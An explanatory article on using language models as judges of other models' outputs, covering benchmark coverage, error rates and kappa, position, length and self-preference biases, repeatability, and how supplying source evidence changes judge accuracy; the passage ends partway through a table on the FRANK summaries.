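# Models as judges of other models' outputs: how reliable they are, and whether they widen what a benchmark can measure

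## What a judge model does and what benchmark coverage means

A benchmark for language models is a set of tasks and a way to score what a model does on them. If every task has a short, fixed answer, a few lines of code can compare the model's answers with stored ones and count the matches. Many newer benchmarks instead use a second language model to assess whether the first model's output is good enough. Researchers call the second model a judge and the practice "LLM-as-a-judge".

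A benchmark might need a judge model when a task leaves no answer string to check. One such task is booking a restaurant table with a web agent, a language model that operates a browser by clicking and typing. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) discuss a user who asks for a table through the reservation site Resy and an agent that books it on a rival site, OpenTable. A program that looks for a Resy confirmation page would fail this run. Rosset and colleagues would pass it, because they assume that the user mainly wants the table and is flexible about the platform unless the request says otherwise. They would also accept an agent rounding $5.95 to $6, but not buying a warranty that nobody asked for. Their decision about Resy is debatable, since the user might have credit there, but scoring the run either way requires interpreting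 the request, which string comparison can't do.

A program can still score bookings and purchases if the benchmark's designers control the website. *LoWAgent* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for web agents, runs on its own sites, so its scoring code can open the database after a run and check that the right records exist, have been removed, or hold the right values. If a task implies that nothing else should change, the code checks that too. For tasks that ask a question, the code normalizes characters and numeral formats, then accepts any answer that contains an expected value and none of the alternatives on an exclusion list, so an agent can't pass by listing several possible answers.

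On a live restaurant site the designers have no such access, and the site keeps changing. Xue, Qi and colleagues (*An Illusion of Progress?*, 2025) drew 650 tasks at random from Mind2Web, an older collection of tasks on real websites, and found that 47% were no longer valid or had an outdated reference solution. A rule that depends on a particular URL breaks when the site's owner changes it. A judge that reads screenshots is more likely to keep working after such a change, which is much of the reason for using one.

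### The judge as a function

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, define a judge in its basic form as a function from an output and a supplied context to a verdict:

ŷ = J(x, C)

In the restaurant case, x is the agent's trajectory, the record of its actions, what it observed and its final answer. The context C holds the user's request and the grading instructions, and the verdict ŷ is "success" or "failure". The judge has only x, C and whatever it learned in training. If the booking failed on the restaurant's server and no screenshot shows it, a judge of this basic kind cannot tell. *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) divides the context into the type of evaluation, the criteria and an optional reference answer, and lets the function return an explanation and suggestions for improvement along with the verdict.

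"Verifier" is a broader term than "judge" and covers anything that decides whether a task was done correctly. Some verifiers, such as LoWAgent's database check, don't use a judge model at all. The one Rosset and colleagues built makes many calls to language models.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three forms of judge that are still in use, including pairwise comparison and single-answer grading. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. The number of comparisons grows quickly, since ten models make 45 pairs and twenty make 190. In single-answer grading, the judge gives one answer a score, say from 1 to 10. This scales far better, but the scores may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the judge model changes. The two forms can also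 contradict each other. Li and colleagues note that a judge may give answer A a 5 and answer B a 4, then fail to prefer A when it sees them side by side. It may also prefer A to B and B to C without preferring A to C, in which case no consistent ranking exists.

The remaining form on Zheng and colleagues' list puts a reference answer into the prompt for comparison. A judge that works without one is called "reference-free". They tested this form on ten maths questions, showing each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of twenty judgments. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, accepted a wrong answer in 14 of the 20. This fell to 6 when GPT-4 was told to solve the problem first, and to 3 when it was given a reference answer, which it had written before seeing the candidates. The sample is very small, but the results suggest that the candidate answers misled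 GPT-4 on problems it could often solve alone.

A rubric, a list of separate criteria, can be used with any of these forms. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of long web searches, arranges the criteria for each task as a tree. Its judge checks the answer and the sources it cites against the criteria at the ends of the branches, and a script combines the results up the tree into one score.

Grading is the most familiar use of a judge, either to rank models on a benchmark or to produce a reward signal for training them. A judge can also choose among several candidate answers to the same question, in the hope of beating a single attempt, or check the answer key for errors. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, found such an error when they drew 10,000 answers per problem from a Llama 3 model on 128 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions. The model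 fell short of a perfect score because one official answer was wrong. Designers now also give judges some of the work of adjudication, which means deciding which answer is right when an output conflicts with the official answer or with another output.

### Where the practice comes from

Other groups were already using GPT-4 as a grader in early 2023, but Zheng and colleagues were the first to study the practice systematically. They had noticed that standard benchmarks such as the multiple-choice test MMLU could not effectively distinguish a raw language model from a version tuned for conversation, although users strongly preferred the tuned one. So they wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, which no program could sensibly grade, and then for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A.

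Six models answered the questions. GPT-4 and 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs, with the humans casting around 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with the humans 85% of the time on the first part of the questions, while the humans agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Those figures leave out ties. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and Zheng and colleagues counted it as a tie when the verdict flipped. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with humans on 66% of 1,343 votes and humans agreed with each other on 63%, against 33% for random guessing. GPT-4 still agreed with humans about as often as they agreed with each other, but both rates were much lower than without ties. GPT-4's agreement with humans also rose from about 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for pairs far apart in quality. The six models ranged from the untuned LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, so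 a fair number of the comparisons were easy. Zheng and colleagues also measured preference, and people can prefer a wrong answer. They found several biases in model judges, such as favoring whichever answer comes first.

### Error rates, balanced accuracy and kappa

When outputs are simply right or wrong, a judge can make two kinds of mistake. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct outputs that it accepts. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, show what the two rates do to a benchmark score. If a model's true pass rate is p, the judge will report

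measured pass rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

If a judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are each the same for two models, the measured difference between the models' pass rates is the true difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, a true difference of ten percentage points is measured as six. If the TPR equals the FPR, the measured difference is zero, whatever the true difference.

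Balanced accuracy puts the same information on a more familiar scale. It is the average of the share of correct outputs accepted and the share of wrong outputs rejected, or (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2, and a coin flip scores 0.5. Collot and colleagues compare two judges that look for violations among 1,000 outputs, 8.3% of which are violations. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and clears 85% of the harmless outputs, while the second catches 57% and clears 92%. The second has higher plain accuracy, 90% to 85%, because most outputs are harmless. The first has higher balanced accuracy, 0.81 to 0.75, and better preserves differences between models. Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of mistake equal weight, which suits comparisons between models. False acceptances may matter more to someone using a judge to select successful runs as training data, and the FPR measures those directly.

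Cohen's kappa takes another route and asks how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human each pass 90 of 100 outputs, and they agree on 90 of the 100. The counts then have to be these:

| | Human passes | Human fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 5 | 5 | 10 |
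| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Two raters who each passed 90% at random would both pass an output 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9) and both fail it 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so chance agreement is 82%. With observed agreement of 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If the human is right every time, this judge accepts 94% of the correct outputs and half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. A judge that passed everything would also agree with the human 90% of the time, but its kappa would be 0.

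One weakness of kappa is that it changes with the share of outputs that pass. If 99% of outputs were correct and the judge in the table kept its two error rates, raw agreement would rise to 94%, kappa would drop to 0.13, and balanced accuracy would stay at 0.72. Collot and colleagues conclude that kappa is the wrong measure for choosing a judge when the true labels are known. That seems right, but often they aren't known, and the best available comparison is with people who disagree among themselves. For this reason, Rosset and colleagues treat their verifier as one more annotator and report kappa. Both balanced accuracy and kappa are better measures than raw agreement. For example, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, put the kappa for an "85% agreement" on MT-Bench at about 0.48, though the 85% leaves out ties.

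### Benchmark coverage

Benchmark coverage is the range of tasks, requirements and valid solutions that a benchmark's scoring can tell apart correctly. Correctness is the most important part of this definition, because a coin flip can produce a verdict on any task without covering it. Where designers list a benchmark's requirements one by one, they can measure part of its coverage as the share of requirements that some check tests.

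One way a judge model widens a benchmark's coverage is by scoring tasks that had no checker. AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, includes only questions whose answer is a string that doesn't change over time. Xue and colleagues call this a reasonable compromise, but note that it excludes both questions that need current information and tasks, such as making a booking, that don't end in an answer string. They used a judge to score Online-Mind2Web, their own benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. Of the nine live-website benchmarks listed in Mind2Web 2, all four that score by answer matching use only answers that stay the same, while all three that use a judge allow answers that change. One rule-based benchmark, Mind2Web-Live, also allows changing answers, so a judge isn't strictly necessary, but Xue and colleagues found that changes to the websites can break its rules.

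Coverage also grows when the scoring accepts valid solutions that an earlier checker rejected. WebArena is a benchmark of simulated websites with rule-based scoring. In results that Xue and colleagues compare, human raters passed 55.1% of the runs by an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the rules passed 30.8%, so the rules rejected at least 24 of every 100 runs that were scored even though a person accepted them. Xue and colleagues' own judge passed 52.6% when it ran on GPT-4o, close to the human figure, but only 33.3% when it ran on o4-mini, another OpenAI model. Replacing rules with a judge therefore does not by itself guarantee better coverage. Even the 52.6% is close to the human figure only as a total, because the judge and the humans may have passed different runs.

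The other way to widen a benchmark is to score aspects of behaviour it used to ignore. *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) has a judge answer four questions about each run: whether the agent succeeded, whether it got stuck in loops, whether it caused unintended side effects, and whether it did the task in the best way. Rosset and colleagues score the process separately from the outcome. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall gets full marks for process but fails on outcome, whereas a plain success rate would treat it the same as an agent that never found the product. Ordinary programs can do some of this scoring; LoWAgent, for example, catches unintended changes with database checks. The case for a judge is stronger on sites the designers don't control, and for side effects that nobody thought to list beforehand. But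 the judge can get each added question wrong, and its agreement with humans about success is weak evidence that it will agree with them about loops.

### Two other meanings of "coverage"

Papers on judges use the word "coverage" for at least two other quantities. In *Trust or Escalate* (2024), it is the share of items on which the judge gives a verdict instead of abstaining. "Commit rate" is a less confusing name for this. The judge gives a verdict only if its confidence reaches a threshold, which the user sets to keep disagreement with humans below a chosen limit. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the word in the same way for a reference-free judge that marks factual answers true or false. With an allowed error rate of 20%, a judge based on the model Qwen3-14B committed to a verdict on about 45% of the trivia questions in one dataset from its own knowledge.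 The remaining questions went to a web search and a second attempt. Lowering the confidence threshold would raise the commit rate, typically by letting in more wrong verdicts, but would not increase benchmark coverage.

Brown and colleagues use "coverage" for the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of many attempts. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, a DeepSeek model's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. Coverage in this sense describes the model that produces the answers. It equals oracle accuracy, the accuracy of a chooser that always picks a correct answer when there is one. The same unit tests scored the bug fixes throughout, so the benchmark's own coverage, meaning what it can measure, did not change.

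## Testing a judge against trusted labels

To measure a judge's error rates, a tester needs a sample of outputs, including close and hard cases, with correctness labels that don't come from the judge. The tester runs the judge on the sample several times, showing every pair of answers in both orders. The tester then compares the verdicts with the labels to calculate kappa and two error rates, and should report these with intervals.

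### Choosing the outputs and the labels

Which judge looks best can depend on the outputs used to test it. Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers on three sets of answer pairs and collected about 541,000 judgments. MT-Bench contains human preferences, JudgeBench has 350 items labeled for objective correctness, and RewardBench has nearly 3,000 pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the abstract gives the largest shift as 14). MiniMax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th.

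Some of this movement in rank is probably noise. All 21 kappas on MT-Bench lie between 0.38 and 0.51, so a tiny difference can move a judge several places. On JudgeBench they range from 0.27 to 0.88, with Llama near the bottom at 0.28. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, scored 0.45, 0.45 and 0.46 on MT-Bench, but 0.31, 0.49 and 0.61 on JudgeBench. Someone who chose a judge for maths and code by its MT-Bench score could easily have picked a poor one. Norman and colleagues recommend testing on at least two benchmarks, one of preferences and one of correctness. A sample from the judge's actual task would be better, provided it includes enough close comparisons to distinguish the candidate judges.

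A sample with a larger share of hard cases than ordinary use will usually overstate the judge's error rate. Reporting error rates for easy and hard cases separately lets readers weight them by how often each kind occurs.

For maths and code, a known answer or a program can often supply the label. Elsewhere, the tester needs people to label outputs, or has to create outputs whose labels follow from how they were made. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool for creating such outputs, released by the research organisation RAND. The tool has a language model rewrite an output. One rewrite violates the rubric, so the judge should change its verdict. Others alter only the spacing, wording or length, so the verdict should stay the same. For agents, one model plans a series of edits to the transcript and another carries them out.

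People still need to check transcripts that are made to fit a label. Dev and colleagues made 16 agent transcripts meant to break the rubric, and reviewers had to edit 14 of them, mainly because the rewriting model's safety training interfered. Reviewers had to edit only 2 of the 16 transcripts meant to satisfy the rubric.

### Swapping the order and repeating the run

If the right answer always comes first, a judge that always picks the first answer gets a perfect score. The standard loader for RewardBench puts the answer labeled as better first in every pair, so Norman and colleagues had to shuffle the pairs. Shuffling stops such a judge from getting a high score, but it doesn't show which verdicts depend on the order. That requires running each pair in both orders.

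Repeated runs measure how often a judge contradicts itself on identical input. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested this on 29 tasks in ten categories, each with two good answers, one from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer alone 50 times. The flip rate, which is the share of trials that differ from the judge's most common verdict on a task, averaged 13.6% but varied widely across tasks. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, while 28% of tasks had a flip rate above 20% and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because a judge could also declare a tie.

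These figures come from a stress test, since Yagubyan chose closely matched answers. He also shuffled their order between trials, so position rather than chance may explain some of the flips. But the single scores were also noisy. One score on the ten-point scale had a margin of error of about 1.2 points, while the average gap between the two answers' scores was less than 0.4 points.

A common remedy is to set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. This cut the flip rate to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Stronger models aren't fully repeatable at temperature zero either. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran four judges ten times each on Google's cloud platform and found flip rates from 0.13% to 9.7%, depending on the judge. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the sets of top models were the same in all ten runs, but with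 two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

Voting helps, but it can require many trials. In Yagubyan's data, a majority of 11 trials matched the 50-trial majority 95% of the time on average. For the less stable half of the tasks, even 50 trials weren't enough to reach 95%. Ayyagari recommends at least five runs. Both studies found that the setup around the model affects the results. Rewording Yagubyan's prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases. In one of Ayyagari's pilots, his code couldn't read about 24% of Gemini's verdicts until he forced the model to use a fixed format. A tester who silently drops such verdicts tests the judge on only part of the sample.

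Taking more votes from the same judge averages out its random errors but not its systematic ones, so the majority verdict may still be wrong. A judge that always picked the first answer would agree with itself perfectly, but on shuffled pairs it would be right only half the time. Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly consistent but biased by the order of the answers. Qwen 3 8B had a repeat consistency of 0.992, the highest in the study, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But the share of comparisons won by the first answer was 19 percentage points away from the 50% expected of an unbiased judge, and swapping the answers changed 37% of its verdicts on JudgeBench. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a consistency of 0.988, and its share of first-answer wins was 12.5 points away from 50%.

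### Reporting agreement and both error rates

On MT-Bench, kappa was 33.8 to 41.3 points lower than raw agreement for every judge that Norman and colleagues tested. They attribute the gap to agreement by chance, but chance can't explain all of it. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of one third, 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, not the 0.48 they report. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties, which their raw figure excludes and their kappa seems to include. With ties included, a kappa of 0.48 corresponds to raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4. If so, ties account for about 20 points of the gap and chance for about 17.

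The two error rates matter because judges with the same accuracy can fail in opposite ways. Dev and colleagues gave four judges the edited transcripts from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents:

| Judge | Bad transcripts accepted (of 16) | Good transcripts rejected (of 16) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 1 | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 1 | 81% |
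| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 | 4 | 81% |

Claude Opus 4.5 missed violations, while Gemini 2.5 Pro raised false alarms. (Dev and colleagues treat a violation as the positive case, so their "false negative rate" is the false positive rate as defined here.) But 16 transcripts are too few to rank the judges. Opus missed 5 of 16, which gives a 95% interval of about 14% to 56% for its error rate. The same error rate on 200 bad transcripts would give an interval of 25% to 38%. The interval's width depends on the number of wrong outputs in the sample. If 90% of outputs are correct, a random sample of 200 will contain only about 20 wrong ones, so it makes sense to add more wrong outputs.

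Rerunning the judge doesn't add prompts to the sample. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, Ayyagari couldn't statistically separate four to six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. The main cause was the limited number of prompts, so the problem would have remained even with a perfectly repeatable judge.

Dev and colleagues also ran about ten items per test on three other benchmarks. Judges matched the expected verdict 63% to 79% of the time on FORTRESS and 61% to 74% on HarmBench, two safety benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no verdicts. On Persuade, a set of student essays scored from 1 to 6, judges matched the expected score only 37% to 53% of the time, although in most tests their scores were off by a point or less on average. Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes upset judges more than paraphrases do. The essay results only weakly support this, because judges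 averaged just 37.5% on exact copies, about the same as on two of the three layout tests. Measuring the effect of a layout change requires subtracting the errors judges make without it.

### Position bias

Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, separate the effect of answer order from random variation between runs. They count how often a judge's verdict changes when the answers swap places, then subtract how often it changes when the same prompt is run twice. For two judges from 2024, the difference was 37 verdicts in 100 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and 21 in 100 (an early GPT-4o). For five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, it was at most 6 in 100.

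That is a large improvement, but it doesn't hold for every recent model on every task. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports swap tests on SummEval, a set of summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5, released in late 2025, gave order-dependent verdicts on 908 pairs, and on 794 of these it chose whichever answer came second. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 such pairs. Yet Haiku 4.5 was the most repeatable of Ayyagari's four judges, and its position bias on MT-Bench was just 4 points, so low position bias on one dataset doesn't guarantee it on another.

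Telling the judge to ignore the order of the responses isn't enough to remove position bias. Lukassen and colleagues did so in all their prompts and still found the bias in all eight of the "typed decision models" they tested. These models are a new kind of cheap judge that returns a probability for each allowed answer without writing any text. Averaging the probabilities from both orders cancels the bias by construction. In their tests, this doubled the cost and changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points. If a judge returns only a verdict, the tester can count a verdict that flips with the order as a tie, as Zheng and colleagues did, but this produces more ties.

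### Length bias

The simplest measure of length bias is the correlation between the judge's verdict and the difference in length between two answers. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 for all 21 judges, and suggest that length is now a much smaller concern than it was in 2023. This measure is weak because it doesn't hold quality constant. If longer answers are often better, a judge that is biased against length could have a correlation near zero.

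Controlled tests give a more mixed result. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, wrote pairs of answers with the same content, one terse and one with authoritative-sounding clauses that added nothing. GPT-4o-mini preferred the elaborate version every time. It penalised obvious filler, so it was rewarding the appearance of substance. Of the 15 judges tested, several cheap ones shared this bias and frontier models didn't. Lukassen and colleagues found that newer judges may err in the other direction. When they padded the better answer, all five judges from 2026 switched away from it often enough to count as biased. Many readers would also mark down a padded answer, so whether this is a fault depends on what the benchmark is meant to reward. In a test that pads only the worse answer, a judge that dislikes padding will appear accurate.

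It is tempting to estimate the bias from the verdicts and subtract it. Xu and colleagues show why this can't work with comparisons alone. Suppose that each answer has a quality q and that x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. If c is the strength of the bias, a standard model of the judge is

log-odds of preferring A to B = (q_A + c·x_A) − (q_B + c·x_B)

The model's predictions depend only on the sum q + c·x, where q is an answer's quality, x is whether it is elaborate, and c is the judge's preference for elaboration. If q rises by some amount for every elaborate answer and c falls by the same amount, the predicted verdicts stay the same. So we cannot tell from the data whether the judge likes elaboration or the elaborate answers really are better. A statistical package will still return an estimate, but only because it assumes that quality and elaboration are unrelated.

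The correction worked where that assumption held. Xu and colleagues built sets of 30 answers in which exactly five had no false statements, and measured how many of those five each method recovered. For five cheap but competent judges, the correction raised the share recovered by 20 to 32 percentage points. It made no difference for frontier judges, and it made results worse on two existing datasets, SummEval and Nectar, where quality and length were correlated. One way to avoid this problem is to show the judge the same content at two lengths, so that q stays fixed while x changes. The other is to check on ten or more items with trusted labels whether the correction brings the judge closer to those labels.

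### Self-preference

A judge may favor answers that it wrote itself, but a test for this has to account for the possibility that those answers are better. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the scores that ten recent models gave to their own answers and to others'. Before controls, GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 lower. The paper reports that the apparent self-preference disappeared with controls.

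Restricting the test to answers that are known to be wrong removes the difference in quality, but not the difficulty of the question. A judge that got a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, and pick its own wrong answer more or less at random. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, handle this with a second comparison, in which another model's wrong answer takes the place of the judge's own:

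self-preference = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

In both cases the alternative is the same better answer. On a reading comprehension test, Llama 4 Scout chose its own wrong answer 35% of the time, but only 6.5 points of this remained after the subtraction. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure fell from 30% to slightly below zero. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier papers in this way, and about half of the findings lost statistical significance. But on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended requests, the bias rose with size from around zero for the smallest Qwen 2.5 models to 12 points for the 32B version. Most of the models they tested are now old, so the size of the bias in current judges is uncertain.

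Self-preference can also be mistaken for position bias. Yagubyan reports that GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer in 21 of 29 tasks, but the answer labelled "A" came from GPT-4o-mini. He acknowledges that his design can't separate the two explanations.

There is less evidence on remedies for self-preference than for position bias. Letting the judge reason step by step did little in Roytburg and colleagues' controlled tests. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compares a judge's preference with the verdicts of three other models, found that the style of the answers affects the bias and that changing the style can reduce it. Using a different model as the judge may not be enough if the two models are closely related. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favor models from their own family and models that behave similarly.

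### When the labels themselves are uncertain

Suppose two people each label outputs as right or wrong, are each correct 90% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on 82% of outputs (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), while a perfect judge will agree with each of them on 90%. So a judge can agree with people more often than people agree with each other, as GPT-4 did on MT-Bench. A judge that agreed with one of these people on more than 90% of outputs would have to share some of that person's mistakes.

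Preferences may have no correct label. If 70% of people prefer answer A, a judge that picks A will agree with 70% of them, and no judge can do better on that pair. Yagubyan cites kappas of only 0.3 to 0.6 among people who rate generated text on subjective tasks. Zheng and colleagues found that humans agreed with each other 63% of the time on MT-Bench when ties were included, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement is one third. The 21 judges had kappas between 0.38 and 0.51. The limited agreement between people probably explains much of why the judges' scores on MT-Bench are so close together, since even a much better judge could not score much higher.

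Yagubyan compares his judges' 86% agreement with themselves with the 81% agreement between humans on MT-Bench. These figures aren't comparable, because the human one measures agreement between two different people. The 76% agreement between his two judges is a closer match.

Wrong labels distort the error rate most for whichever kind of output is rarer. If 900 outputs are correct and 100 are wrong, a labeller who gets 5% of each kind wrong will mark 140 as wrong, including 45 that are correct. A perfect judge accepts those 45, so its measured false positive rate is 32% even though its true rate is zero. Before blaming the judge, a tester should have a second person recheck the outputs where the judge and the label disagree. That person should also recheck some outputs where they agree, without knowing which are which, because rechecking only the disagreements can only change labels in the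 judge's favor.

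## Giving the judge the evidence it needs

A judge can disagree with trusted labels because it reasons badly or because its input leaves out a fact it needs to judge correctly. A stronger model may fix the bad reasoning but not the missing information. So before paying for a better judge, it helps to work out how well any judge could do with the same input.

### The ceiling on accuracy

Suppose a web agent clicks "Reserve" in 100 runs, and every record ends there with the same screenshots. The booking went through in 60 runs and failed on the restaurant's server in the other 40, but the judge can't tell the two groups apart. It is right 60% of the time if it passes every run, 40% if it fails every run, and 52% if it passes a random 60% of them (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). Better reasoning can't raise its accuracy above 60%.

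More generally, let e be everything the judge can see about a case. The best policy is to give the likelier verdict every time e appears, so

best possible accuracy = Σ P(e) × max[P(correct | e), P(wrong | e)]

The ceiling is the probability of the likelier verdict, averaged over inputs. If half of a benchmark's runs end on a clear confirmation or error page and the other half end like the 100 runs above, the ceiling is 80% (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6).

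Plain accuracy overstates the judge's ability in this example. A judge that can't tell successful bookings from failed ones accepts the same share of each, so its balanced accuracy is 50% even when its plain accuracy is 60%.

Extra evidence raises the ceiling only if it changes the best verdict for some cases. Suppose a server log sorts the 100 runs into two groups of 50. If 90% of the first group and 30% of the second succeeded, the judge should pass the first and fail the second, and the ceiling rises to 80%. If the success rates are 70% and 50%, the judge can't do better than passing every run, and the ceiling stays at 60%. Extra evidence can't lower the ceiling, because an ideal judge could ignore it, but real judges are not always good at ignoring evidence.

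A judge can also draw on what it learned in training. It can reject the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia without a source document. But its training won't cover the contents of a private database, and it may get public facts wrong. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a possible example of a judge being misled by relying on its training. They used questions from HaluEval, a dataset that pairs correct answers with invented ones. When their judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, saw only an answer, it wrongly flagged 20% of the correct ones. This rose to 54% when it also saw the question, and fell to 15% when it saw the question and a supporting text. They attribute the rise to the judge producing its own answer to the question and marking down anything different, but they couldn't confirm this because the wording of the prompts also differed.

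### The same judges with and without the source

In their main comparison, Kumar and colleagues ran each judge twice with the same prompt, once with the material the output was supposed to respect (the "informed" judge) and once without it (the "blind" judge). In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. A system that answers from retrieved passages replied that the passages didn't contain enough information to say. A blind judge found nothing wrong with this answer in three runs. When the same judge saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

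The clearest results come from LLM-AggreFact, a collection of claims that people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a source document. Kumar and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as judges on 1,100 of these claims, 100 from each of the collection's 11 datasets, with equal numbers of each label. Without the document, the judges' balanced accuracy was between 0.565 and 0.587, not much better than a coin flip. In this condition, Opus scored only about one percentage point higher than Gemini, though it costs 10 to 17 times as much per token. With the document, the judges' balanced accuracy rose to between 0.775 and 0.795.

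The three judges tested did about equally badly without the document. A judge that remembered more of the underlying facts might do better, so these blind scores aren't a measured ceiling. Kumar and colleagues make the same point and call the scores a plateau.

The choice of judge still matters once the judge has the evidence. Kumar and colleagues tested judges on RAGTruth, a set of answers in which people have marked the errors. They scored each judge by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that are right. Gemini, the cheaper model, scored 0.336 with the source, beating Opus without it, which scored 0.217. But with the source, Opus, the stronger model, scored 0.476, well ahead of Gemini, though it was barely better than Gemini when neither had the source.

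The source didn't always help much. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on HaluEval's dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. For translations out of English, judges found 7 to 11 percentage points fewer errors when they saw the English original. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the original drew the judge's attention to whether the meaning had carried over into a language it reads less well, and away from errors visible in the translation itself.

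All three authors work for a company, Hosho, and they used only a few judges, mostly Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments and tested 81. Only 32 met the bar they had set, though 50 went in the predicted direction. Most attempts to derive numbers from their theory failed, while most predictions that an informed judge would beat a blind one held up. They kept the predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify when they wrote them. The LLM-AggreFact result is still fairly convincing, because it holds for all three judges and uses existing human labels.

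### How much of the source to show

A judge rarely needs the whole source. Kumar and colleagues borrow a condition for shortening it from cybernetics, the study of control systems. A shortened version is good enough if any two sources that would call for different verdicts on the same output still differ after shortening. For the question about the second floor, the judge needs the sentence with the price range but not the rest of the passage.

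Kumar and colleagues tested a judge on 166 answers from RAGTruth, showing it only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% when it had the full source. It also raised slightly more false alarms, 3.73 per error-free answer instead of 3.36, so the result did not meet the standard they had set.

Recall is a weak measure of what those three sentences contributed. When the judge was given only the other 89% of the source, it still found 87% of the errors, but its false alarms nearly tripled. A judge that lacks the relevant passage can keep its recall high by flagging almost everything as an error. The rise in false alarms is better evidence that the three sentences matter, although it was measured on only 33 error-free answers.

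These figures also depend on a small language model that Kumar and colleagues call the matcher. The judge writes its complaints in free text, and the matcher decides whether each one refers to an error that a person marked. No person checked the matcher's decisions. A second model reproduced 92% to 96% of them on RAGTruth, which is reassuring, but two models can make the same mistake. The results also depend heavily on the matching method. On a larger RAGTruth sample scored by the matcher, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under a stricter rule that looks for overlapping quotations, the blind judge scored 95% and the informed judge 92%, because a blind judge that quotes most of an answer gets credit for nearly every error in it.

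Many benchmarks already have a reference answer for each task, and it might seem natural to put it next to the source. Kumar and colleagues tried this on FRANK, a set of news summaries with labels for each sentence, using 632 sentences from 310 summaries:

| What the judge saw with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.565 | 80% |
| A human-written reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
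| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

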